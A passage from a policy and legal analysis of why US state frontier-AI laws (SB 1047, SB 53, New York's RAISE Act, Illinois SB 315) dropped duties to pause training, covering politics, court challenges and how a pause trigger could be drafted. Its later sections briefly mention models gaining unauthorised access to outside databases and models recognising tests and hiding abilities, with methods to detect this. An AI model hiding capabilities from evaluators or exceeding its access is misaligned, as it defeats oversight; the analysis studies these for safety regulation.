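The two bills differ most in how much they demanded of developers, so the burden of SB 1047's requirements probably mattered more to Newsom than his veto message suggests. He may instead have changed his mind about thresholds, because the experts he appointed after the veto concluded that thresholds were imperfect but often necessary.

### The argument for evidence first

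Those experts, led by Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, provided the main alternative to the political explanation. Lawmakers may have left out a pause because they sincerely thought it better to learn more first. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, begin from what they call an evidence dilemma. A government that acts early on thin evidence may make useless or unnecessary rules, but if it waits for strong evidence it may act too late, because capabilities can increase suddenly.

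The report's answer was to pass laws that produce evidence. Under its principle of "trust but verify", policymakers would rely on what companies know about their own models, but require them to publish it and let outsiders check it. The report recommended public disclosure, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) released the report in June 2025 and presented it as a framework for policymakers in California and across the country.

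There is a good case for gathering evidence before requiring developers to pause. Such a requirement needs a test result to trigger it, and the report described methods for evaluating models as "nascent and ad hoc". A poor test written into law could stop harmless training runs and miss dangerous ones. Disclosure requirements do less damage if the tests are wrong, and they should help improve the tests.

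But the report did not argue that governments must wait for harm. It noted that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. It also said that the evidence on biological and other weapons had grown in the few months since its March draft. Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed, and OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The report acknowledged that many companies had published frameworks with thresholds meant to trigger action, and said that only time would tell whether real accountability followed.

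The report took no position on any particular bill. A legislator could have accepted all of it and still required developers to state when they would stop training, since those statements would be evidence about how companies manage risk.

### What happened to SB 53

No version of SB 53 from July 2025 onwards contained a duty to stop training or withhold a model. Earlier versions probably did not either, since the bill's official subject in July was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers" (CalCompute is a planned public computing cluster), which suggests that the first drafts dealt with other things.

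The 8 July version of the bill, however, included a weaker requirement than a duty to stop. A developer could release a model despite a catastrophic risk, but it would have had to publish its reasons. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) then proposed requiring developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control after a critical incident. The committee added that, unlike SB 1047, the bill would not require them to have that ability.

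By September, neither requirement appeared in the committee's detailed summary of the bill.

| Version | Training | Use and release | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 5 June 2024 | Do not start if an unreasonable risk remains | "Refrain" from release if an unreasonable risk remains | Build the capability and state when to use it |
| SB 1047, proposed 18 June 2024 | Take "other reasonable measures" | Flat ban on risky commercial or public use | Same, and now includes training |
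| SB 1047, final text, August 2024 | Take reasonable care | Ban extends to most internal use | Same |
| SB 53, July 2025, with proposed amendments | No bar | Give reasons for releasing a model with a catastrophic risk | Disclose whether the capability exists |
| SB 53, September 2025 | No bar | Describe how the developer reviews its safeguards | No duty |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was frank about why the bill had shrunk. Its September analysis lists the ways in which the legislature had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The changes:

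- dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm
- moved risk assessments of internally used models from public reports to confidential summaries
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

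The analysis does not show which groups asked for which of these changes. It also does not specifically mention the two lost disclosures, although the listed item "simplifying disclosure requirements" may cover them.

These concessions are good evidence that opponents had power over the bill, but not that they removed a stop duty from it, because by July the bill had none. The important decision came earlier, when Wiener and the sponsors chose what to propose after the veto. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action were two of the three sponsors of SB 1047, the 2024 bill with a release bar and a shutdown duty. In 2025, they and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, which the committee called "very light-touch".

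Their new approach won over Anthropic but not the trade groups. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised its disclosure rules over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. Since SB 53 contained no duty to stop, these associations would presumably have fought at least as hard against a bill that did.

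### New York's deployment bar

New York is the clearest case of a stop provision that passed a legislature and was then removed in talks with a governor. The RAISE Act that legislators approved in June 2025 forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", nearly the same phrase as in SB 1047. The amended version that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 omitted this prohibition.

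While the bill was on Governor Hochul's desk, Singer and Phillips-Robins explained that she could sign it, veto it, or negotiate the final language with its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. This gives a New York governor a great deal of leverage over individual clauses, since the sponsors know she can veto the bill if they refuse her changes. Singer and Phillips-Robins also reported that parts of the AI industry were lobbying hard against the bill.

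They thought that SB 53 might strengthen the bill's supporters, who could now argue that New York should at least match California. But California's law seems to have served more as an upper limit than as a minimum. New York dropped the deployment bar, which had no counterpart in SB 53.

Hochul and the sponsors negotiated in private, so it is unclear who first asked to remove the bar. Industry had an obvious interest in removing it. Hochul may have wanted one set of rules for companies that operate in both states, which is also a political reason but differs from giving in to lobbyists. The sponsors may have traded the bar for something they valued more, such as the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

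Federal pressure was also strong at the time. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. A state that copied California's law would be less exposed than one with its own prohibition. California had faced federal pressure too. Congress spent part of the summer of 2025 debating a ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 on 1 July, a week before the SB 53 text that contained the new disclosure duties. But federal pressure cannot explain why SB 1047's stop provisions failed, because Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted.

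### Illinois

There is no sign that anyone in Illinois proposed a stop duty. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the bills before the Illinois and New York legislatures in 2025 included provisions for published safety protocols and annual third-party audits. A sponsor could still have proposed a stop duty in an early draft or in private.

SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. These margins do not show that legislators could have demanded much more, because they were voting on the bill as negotiated. A bill with a duty to pause might have attracted the opposition that this one avoided.

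The Illinois audit requirement is more informative than the vote count. California had dropped its audit requirement to placate opponents, yet Illinois adopted one within a year, after the federal executive order. Lawmakers in one state may drop a provision that passes almost unopposed in another, so what opponents could block in California in 2025 is not a reliable guide to what any state could have passed.

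### Were legislators following public opinion?

If voters had opposed a pause, legislators might have left it out for that reason alone. The working group's report cited a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians about generative AI, in which 31 percent said they felt worried, 17 percent pessimistic, 27 percent optimistic, and 11 percent excited. The report reasonably described public opinion as divided, with negative answers leading by 48 percent to 38.

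The survey is little help with the question of a pause. It measured feelings, and a worried person may still oppose a halt if they think China or a less careful company would carry on. It also predates all three laws by at least two years. A useful question would be whether a company should have to stop training a model when tests find it dangerous and the safeguards are not ready, even if its competitors continue.

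The votes do not suggest that legislators feared a backlash against stricter rules. California's Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 and an early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0. New York's legislature approved the deployment bar. In both states, the strong provisions passed the legislature but failed with the governor. Hochul and Newsom also answer to voters, but neither the veto message nor the change in New York's text indicates that voters wanted fewer limits on AI companies.

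### Politics or caution?

The political and evidence-first explanations predict different cuts by lawmakers. Someone who mainly wants better evidence might drop a duty to stop, but would fight to keep audits, incident reports and public risk assessments. California weakened those provisions in September 2025. Singer and Phillips-Robins warned that the higher bar for reporting incidents might hamper governments' ability to address future harms. An alarming near miss is often more useful to learn about than an accident, because officials can still act to prevent the harm. The evidence-first argument may have persuaded Wiener and the sponsors, but it did not keep these provisions from being weakened.

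The timing also counts against the evidence-first explanation. If it were right, support for a stop duty should have grown with the evidence. The evidence on dangerous capabilities did become stronger, but California's legislature passed stop provisions in 2024 and left them out in 2025, and New York removed its deployment bar nine months after approving it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a follow-up written with several of the California report's authors, observes that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed had since been documented, including models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

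A defender of the evidence-first view could answer that a duty to pause requires better tests, not just more evidence of danger. This is a fair reply when the state sets the conditions for a pause. It is weaker against SB 1047's requirement that developers state their own shutdown conditions, and it hardly applies to the July 2025 proposal that developers only disclose whether they could shut a model down.

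Those who want to gather evidence first regard SB 53 as unfinished. Ziosi and co-authors write that it should not be the "final chapter" and that its purpose is to inform later policy. If California's lawmakers were sincerely waiting to learn more, they should become more willing to consider binding limits as the state's annual incident reports arrive from 2027. If they never return to the subject, the appeal to evidence will look more like a reason for not acting.

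Politics therefore better explains why the stop provisions failed in 2024 and in New York, and why SB 53 shrank. It is less certain that politics explains why Wiener left a stop duty out of SB 53 from the start. The veto and the working group both came from Newsom within weeks of each other, and both gave Wiener reason to write a lighter bill. He may have followed the working group's report because he found it convincing, because it showed what Newsom would sign, or both.

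Bill texts cannot settle whether politics explains the lack of a pause requirement, because they record only what someone was willing to propose. If a sponsor leaves a clause out because they expect a veto, the bill's history will not show its removal. The reasons politicians give publicly are also an uncertain guide, as Newsom's objection to size thresholds shows. Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and worked on its successor, has since joined Anthropic, but that is not evidence of what he thought in 2025. The most useful documents would be the drafts that Hochul's office exchanged with Bores and Gounardes, and whatever Wiener's office and the sponsors wrote to each other in the months after the veto.

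## Constitutional objections and the court cases that test them

Legislators might also have left out a pause because they expected a court to strike it down. No American court has ruled on whether a state can make a company stop training an AI model, so lawyers have to argue from cases on other subjects, such as encryption software, pork and hate speech. Those cases suggest that a carefully drafted conditional pause would have a reasonable chance of surviving, and that the disclosure duties the states chose instead were not obviously safer.

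### Is training a model speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the federal government and the states from abridging freedom of speech. The objection to a pause goes as follows:

1. Training a model is speech, or a step in producing speech, so the First Amendment protects it.
2. An order to stop training restricts that speech because of what the model might tell people, and before it has told them anything.
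3. Courts strike down such a restriction unless it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest.
4. A pause fails that test because the state has narrower options, such as punishing people who misuse the model.

Elon Musk's company xAI has argued the first premise in a suit against Colorado. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes every choice the company makes in developing its Grok model as an expressive act. It compares training a model to designing a video game or curating a social media feed, activities the Supreme Court has treated as expression. It also argues that users have a right to receive what Grok writes, even if Grok has no rights of its own.

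The closest precedents concern source code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), federal export rules required a mathematician to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that source code is expressive because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never did, so the ruling is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects code, but said that judges must also consider what the code does. The Second Circuit applied that idea in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what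 the program did rather than what it conveyed.

All three cases were about publishing text that a programmer could read. On day 50 of the hypothetical training run, the developer isn't publishing anything, and thousands of chips are adjusting billions of numbers that nobody could read for their ideas. Under *Corley*, a state could probably regulate what those numbers enable a model to do. The developer does express something when it chooses the training data or gives the model a character, but a pause for weak server security wouldn't restrict those choices. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York officials close a bookshop where prostitution was taking place, because the closure had nothing to do with the books.

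The developer's best reply is that a government cannot avoid the First Amendment by restricting the materials used to produce speech. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that only a handful of large newspapers had to pay. Frontier AI laws also apply to a handful of large companies, whose products mostly generate text and code. A judge who regards a model's output as speech might be suspicious of these laws for the same reason, so the first premise remains unsettled.

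### Which standard a court would apply

If a court does treat training as speech, the outcome depends heavily on the standard of review.

| Standard | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law regulates conduct that expresses nothing | A conceivable legitimate reason |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech but is not aimed at its content | An important interest, and a burden not much greater than necessary |
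| Strict scrutiny | The law depends on what someone says | A compelling interest and the least restrictive means |

The second premise, that a pause restricts speech because of its content, is true of only some pauses. If the trigger is a model's ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, a developer can argue that the state is objecting to the content of the model's output, but that content is irrelevant if the trigger is that a competent thief could steal the weights. A state worried about strict scrutiny could therefore base the trigger more on security.

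A conditional pause might survive even strict review. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on teaching skills to terrorist groups, although it accepted that the ban regulated speech based on its content. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it upheld a law that required a platform with about 170 million American users to be sold or removed from the US market. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech and applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress was concerned about China's access to users' data. A conditional pause is milder in one respect, because the developer can end it by improving its safeguards. But both cases involved federal judgements about national security, to which judges usually defer. A state would get less deference and would need good evidence that the condition triggering its pause identifies a real danger.

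The objection also relies on the doctrine of prior restraint, under which courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop speech in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped that case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the judge was right.

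A stop power, which lets an official decide case by case whether a company may proceed, is the arrangement most exposed to the doctrine of prior restraint. It resembles the export licensing in *Bernstein*, where the panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines. A legislature could reduce the problem by setting narrow criteria and requiring quick judicial review. A deployment bar would also look like a prior restraint if the developer wanted to publish its weights for anyone to download.

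A conditional pause is less open to constitutional challenge, especially if the developer wrote the condition. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect newspapers from a lawsuit for breaking a promise to keep a source's name secret. A state that enforces a developer's own promise to stop training can make a similar argument, though this is harder if the state required the developer to make the promise.

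### Disclosure has its own free speech problem

The First Amendment also protects the right not to speak, so a company can challenge a law that makes it publish a safety framework. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, a state can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply that lenient test to a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices about state-funded services, including abortion.

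On 4 September 2024, the Ninth Circuit decided *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a challenge to a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that the reports would make companies express opinions on politically contested subjects, applied strict scrutiny, and found that the law would probably fail. The decision came days after California's legislature passed SB 1047 and before Newsom vetoed it. By the time Wiener wrote SB 53, the Ninth Circuit had already ruled against a law that made technology companies describe their own policies, so avoiding free speech lawsuits was probably not his main reason for choosing disclosure.

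SB 53 is easier to defend than the social media law because most people agree that mass deaths from a biological weapon would be bad, while they disagree about what counts as hate speech. SB 53 also lets each developer set its own thresholds. But xAI's arguments against Colorado's disclosure rules could easily apply to SB 53. xAI contends that a disclosure is not "purely factual" if it involves predictive judgement, as an assessment of catastrophic risk does. It also argues that a state has little need to compel information that developers already publish. SB 53's findings state that the major developers already had frameworks.

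Courts have disagreed about disclosure laws since then. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013, a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his ruling. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied an intermediate test from a case called *Central Hudson*. The state had to show that the law directly advanced a substantial interest and was no more extensive than necessary. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but not the likelihood it needed for an injunction. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

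In August 2026, New York judge John Cronan dismissed X's challenge to the Stop Hiding Hate Act, which closely resembles the California law that had lost in the Ninth Circuit. Cronan compared the disclosures to calorie counts on a menu, which are factual even though Burger King chooses to sell more calories than a salad chain (Stempel, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X challenging New York hate speech law*).

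The most worrying ruling for SB 53 may come from a challenge to two California climate disclosure laws. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups brought the challenge under the First Amendment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. By early November 2026, the Ninth Circuit had allowed the state to require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it had temporarily blocked the requirement to report climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A framework or a summary of catastrophic risks looks more like a report on financial risk than a report on emissions. California's legislators could not have foreseen this ruling in 2025, but it undercuts the idea that disclosure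 is constitutionally safe.

### Stopping a training run in another state

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not control business wholly outside its borders, or burden national commerce far more than the local benefits justify. A state's pause order might do both, because it could stop work at a data centre in another state, on a model intended for customers everywhere, while most of the people it protected lived outside the state that issued it.

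The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in cramped conditions, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, rejecting the argument that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how people in other states do business. A footnote left room for a narrower rule against directly regulating out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. xAI relies on that rule.

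California could usually show a connection. The complaint lists xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as headquartered there. An order to stop training would go to managers in the state, even if the chips were in Texas. New York and Illinois would find it harder to justify an order to a California company about a data centre in Texas. They could instead copy the pork law and forbid developers to sell a model in the state if they had trained it past its threshold without safeguards. A developer could avoid that rule by not selling there, and the rule would not cover a model that the developer kept for its own staff.

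The difference between training a model and farming pigs helps the developer's case. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere, but if Illinois required a company to pause training a single model, the company would have to stop the whole run.

Even if a state may regulate the run, its law must pass the test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). A law that treats local and outside businesses alike is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Suppose a pause would cost $200 million in delay and reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. The expected benefit to the country is $1 billion, five times the cost. But if the harm would be spread evenly across the population, California's share of that benefit is about 12 percent, or $120 million, and Illinois's is about 4 percent,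 or $40 million. Each share is less than the $200 million cost, so the pause looks too expensive for either state acting alone.

Courts don't do this arithmetic, and they are unlikely to count a company's costs as the only burden or to put an exact dollar value on a danger to life. In *Ross*, several justices doubted that judges could weigh economic costs against other kinds of benefit at all. The "clearly excessive" standard also gives a state some margin, so California would probably win on these numbers, though Illinois would be at greater risk of losing. No court has applied *Pike* to an order to stop training.

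The RAISE Act requires some link to New York, which is a sensible precaution against a Commerce Clause objection. SB 53 has no such limit. If California's drafters had feared the Commerce Clause enough to give up a mandatory pause, they would presumably have required a link to California.

### Vagueness, takings and delegation

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it forbids. Opponents could raise this objection to a rule against training a model that poses an "unreasonable risk". But courts tolerate more imprecision in rules for businesses, and ordinary negligence law already depends on what is reasonable. In the California training data case, Judge Bernal thought that a requirement for a "high-level summary" was probably clear enough because the statute listed twelve topics to include. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes him as reasoning that a list of factors can be clear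 without being exhaustive. A pause rule based on a stated score on a named test would be clearer than SB 1047's language about unreasonable risk, and clearer still if the developer had chosen the test.

The takings objection is that a pause deprives a developer of property without compensation by leaving it with idle chips and a partly trained model. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Judges consider the economic loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action. A developer that can resume as soon as it secures its servers has a weak case. Even if it won, the government would usually have to pay compensation, and the pause could continue.

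Disclosure requirements may also be more vulnerable than a pause to trade secret claims, because a pause wouldn't require developers to reveal any secrets. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* describes xAI's argument that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, though the court denied the injunction. SB 53 reduces the risk of such claims by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

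The third objection is that lawmakers cannot delegate their power to a private company, and making a developer's own safety framework legally binding might seem to do that. The Supreme Court objected to a similar delegation in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), where a statute let a majority of coal producers and miners set terms for the rest. But a safety framework binds only the company that wrote it. If the objection were sound, it would also defeat SB 53's existing requirement that developers comply with their frameworks, so it can't explain why legislators left out only the pause.

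Giving officials too much discretion is a more serious concern. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general redefine which developers it covered. The final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this change among the bill's concessions to opponents, but does not suggest that the original power was unconstitutional.

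### What the federal executive order can do

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but overriding a state's AI law generally takes a federal statute or a regulation that an agency issues under powers Congress has given it. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directs federal officials but is neither a statute nor such a regulation, so a state does not break the law by ignoring the order's policy.

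Federal officials can still put pressure on states over their AI laws. In January 2026, the attorney general created an AI Litigation Task Force through a Justice Department memo that makes challenging state AI laws its sole responsibility. The memo lists unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce among the grounds for suing. The executive order also directs agencies to look for ways to withhold some federal funds, consider rules that might override state laws, and prepare a proposal for Congress. All these measures depend on powers that the order cannot create. A judge would decide a lawsuit under the Constitution and existing statutes, and Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI safety that a pause could conflict with.

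Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. A state pause on training would seem to fall squarely within that ban. SB 53's framework duty might too, so a legislature worried about preemption would not necessarily be safer requiring disclosure instead of a pause.

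SB 53 makes some allowance for federal law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the state's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a designated federal standard if that standard is at least as strict as SB 53. The drafters therefore gave some thought to overlapping rules, although this provision would work just as well in a law that required a pause.

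### Colorado's retreat and the other lawsuits

The federal government first intervened against a state AI law in Colorado, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado's 2024 act required AI developers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It also required them to disclose how they managed the risk. On 9 April 2026, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, bringing six claims that covered free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection.

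The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April with an equal protection claim. It objected that the act made companies prevent unintentional differences between racial groups or the sexes while permitting some discrimination to increase diversity. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the judge let the department join under a civil rights statute that gives the federal government an automatic right to join important equal protection cases. The department could not use that statute to join a challenge to a pause law with no provisions on race or sex. It would have to bring its own suit or ask a judge's permission to join someone else's.

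Three days later, with the agreement of all sides, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement without deciding whether xAI is right. Colorado cannot investigate or penalise violations until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI need not make that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session.

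On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a much narrower act. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) explains that businesses must notify people before using automated systems in important decisions, and offer them explanations and appeals when the decision goes against them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Weiser scheduled a hearing on the implementing rules for 26 October. As of mid-November, the docket showed no injunction motion and no ruling on the constitutional claims.

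Colorado had wanted to change the act long before xAI sued, so the lawsuit alone does not explain the repeal. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the act, Weiser had called it problematic, and a state working group had proposed the replacement text in March, before the lawsuit. The lawsuit may well have persuaded legislators to act, since they had failed to fix the law in 2025. Federal officials seem to have found the old act a useful target even after its repeal. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a federal proposal in July still singled it out.

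Another xAI case deals more directly with a ban. Minnesota prohibited AI tools that generate realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI sued in July 2026 on free speech grounds. In September, a judge refused an injunction, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional, and xAI has appealed.

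| Law | What it requires or bans | Latest step in the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI act and its replacement | Originally reasonable care and disclosure, now notice, explanations and appeals | Enforcement frozen by agreement in April 2026; no ruling on the claims |
| California's AB 2013 | Summaries of training data | Judge refused an injunction in March; appeals court heard the case in November |
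| California's climate laws | Reports on emissions and financial risk | Appeals court allowed some reports and temporarily blocked others |
| New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act | Reports on content moderation | Judge dismissed the suit in August |
| Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools | Ban on a type of AI tool | Judge refused an injunction in September; xAI appealed |

No one appears to have brought a constitutional challenge to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. This is partly because the framework duties in New York and Illinois have not started, but SB 53 has been in force for eleven months. Companies also have less reason to sue over a document they had mostly published already than over an order that could set back their training by months.

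### Did these objections shape the laws?

The public record contains little sign that the people who wrote and narrowed the bills raised constitutional concerns, as they should have if those concerns were the main reason for leaving out a pause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the concessions that shrank SB 53 and did not describe any as a response to a constitutional problem. Newsom raised no constitutional objection in his veto message the year before. The legislatures of California and New York had both passed prohibitions on releasing dangerous models, so most of their members were evidently willing to take the legal risk.

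This evidence is weaker than it looks, because lawyers usually advise governors and legislators in private. If Hochul's lawyers told her in late 2025 that New York's deployment bar would attract a federal lawsuit, that advice would probably not appear in the public record. Still, a legislature that has legal doubts about one clause can make it severable, so that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes the clause down. Legal doubts alone are therefore less likely to stop a sponsor from proposing a pause.

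A better version of the explanation is that states feared being sued more than they feared losing. Colorado shows why they might, since the state cannot enforce its law even though nobody has proved it unconstitutional. But xAI sued Colorado months after California and New York had chosen disclosure, so the case can't have influenced them. Only Illinois could have learned from it, and its legislature passed SB 315, including the audit requirement, within about two months of the lawsuit.

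Federal drafters don't face preemption or the limits on state power over interstate commerce, so if these were the main obstacles, federal bills should include a pause more often than state bills do. The evidence is mixed. The House draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, much as the states do, but other bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models. The executive branch has also been willing to interrupt the use of a model. In June 2026, according to Faegre Drinker, it issued an export-control directive against foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone in order to comply.

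These federal examples fit the idea that concerns about interstate commerce discourage states from trying similar rules. They can also be explained more simply, because national security is a federal responsibility and a company cannot escape a federal rule by leaving one state's market. The examples are clearer evidence against the free speech explanation, since the First Amendment binds Congress as much as it binds California, yet sponsors of the stricter federal bills have proposed blocking models.

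## Whether a pause duty can be drafted and enforced

A legislature that expected to win in court would still have to draft the duty and get companies to obey it. Drafting is difficult but manageable, and regulators of drugs, aircraft and mines have already solved parts of the problem. Enforcement is the more serious problem because a company that pauses while its rivals continue can lose far more money than it would be fined under the three state laws.

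### Choosing a trigger

A pause clause needs an event that triggers the pause. SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" standard left this to judgement, so two careful engineers could disagree about whether the same test result qualified.

A trigger is clearer when each half of the if-then commitment is defined by a number. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, draw on practice in aviation and nuclear power to pair indicators of how dangerous the model is and how good the protections are. For the biological weapon example, the danger indicator might be the share of laboratory planning problems that a novice can solve with the model's help. The protection indicator might be the number of hours a hired team needs to get past the model's refusals or gain access to its weights.

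Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The median overall score was 18 percent, but a framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could do much better without any new science.

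A legislature could require the pair of measurements and let the developer propose the numbers, subject to someone else's approval. It should not specify the test itself in the statute, because developers replace their tests faster than legislatures amend laws.

### How much evidence to require

No test identifies every dangerous model and clears every harmless one, so the clause will miss some dangerous training runs or pause some harmless ones. Suppose that 10 out of 100 runs produce a model past the threshold. A cautious standard, which pauses a run unless tests rule out the danger, might stop 9 of the 10 dangerous runs and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. A strict standard, which pauses a run only on clear proof of danger, might stop 5 dangerous runs and 2 harmless ones.

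The cautious standard therefore catches four more dangerous runs but causes 16 more needless pauses. If each needless pause costs $200 million, the total is $3.2 billion, or $800 million for each extra dangerous run caught. That is worth paying if an unprotected dangerous run has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion, but not if the chance is 0.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but anyone who thinks the tests are too poor to justify a pause is implicitly making a judgement about numbers like them.

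A two-stage clause reduces the cost of false alarms. A worrying result on a quick test could start a five-day pause while the developer runs fuller tests, and only a second bad result would extend it. If a 30-day pause costs $200 million, a five-day false alarm costs about $33 million.

Models that recognise tests are harder to assess, because a low score may mean the model was holding back. Testers can disguise a test as ordinary work, or examine a version of the model that has not yet learned to refuse requests. They can also train the model briefly on correct answers to see whether a hidden ability appears. Researchers have recovered abilities this way from models they had trained to hide them, but the method might not work on a more capable model that was hiding abilities for its own reasons.

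A pause clause can put the burden on the developer by not counting a result as a pass if the model shows signs of recognising the test. Eventually, a developer might be unable to get a valid pass at all. The trigger for a pause would then have to depend on something the model cannot fake, such as how much computing power was used to train it or whether a hired team can steal its weights. This would stop more harmless training runs, but the developer would still have a way to resume.

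### What has to stop

A ban on all training during a pause would block safety work the pause is meant to allow, because engineers have to train a model to strengthen its refusals. But an exemption for safety work creates a loophole, since developers could use the same chips and methods to improve the model's other abilities. Limiting the computing power for exempt work would narrow the loophole. For a planned run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, a 1 percent limit would allow 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations for safety work, which should be plenty for training refusals but far too few to finish the run.

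The duty should also cover the developer's other training runs. Otherwise, the developer could stop one run and start another on the same data. Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with this by covering any model with equal or greater capabilities.

Internal use needs limits too. If staff use the day-50 model to write code for its successor, the company keeps much of the advantage the pause was supposed to suspend. A sensible clause would allow staff to use the model only for testing and for fixing the safeguards.

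Customers would notice if a company failed to withdraw a model from sale, but outsiders would find it much harder to confirm that a training run had stopped. The run in the example would need about 43,000 chips for 100 days if each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second. A building with that many chips is hard to hide, but during a pause the developer would probably use them to serve customers, so outsiders could tell little from the building's electricity use about whether training had stopped.

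Job logs, saved copies of the model and traffic between chips would be better evidence. In conventional training, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while chips that serve customers work in much smaller groups. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of the process generating text. An inspector would therefore need access to the logs and the engineers as well as the building.

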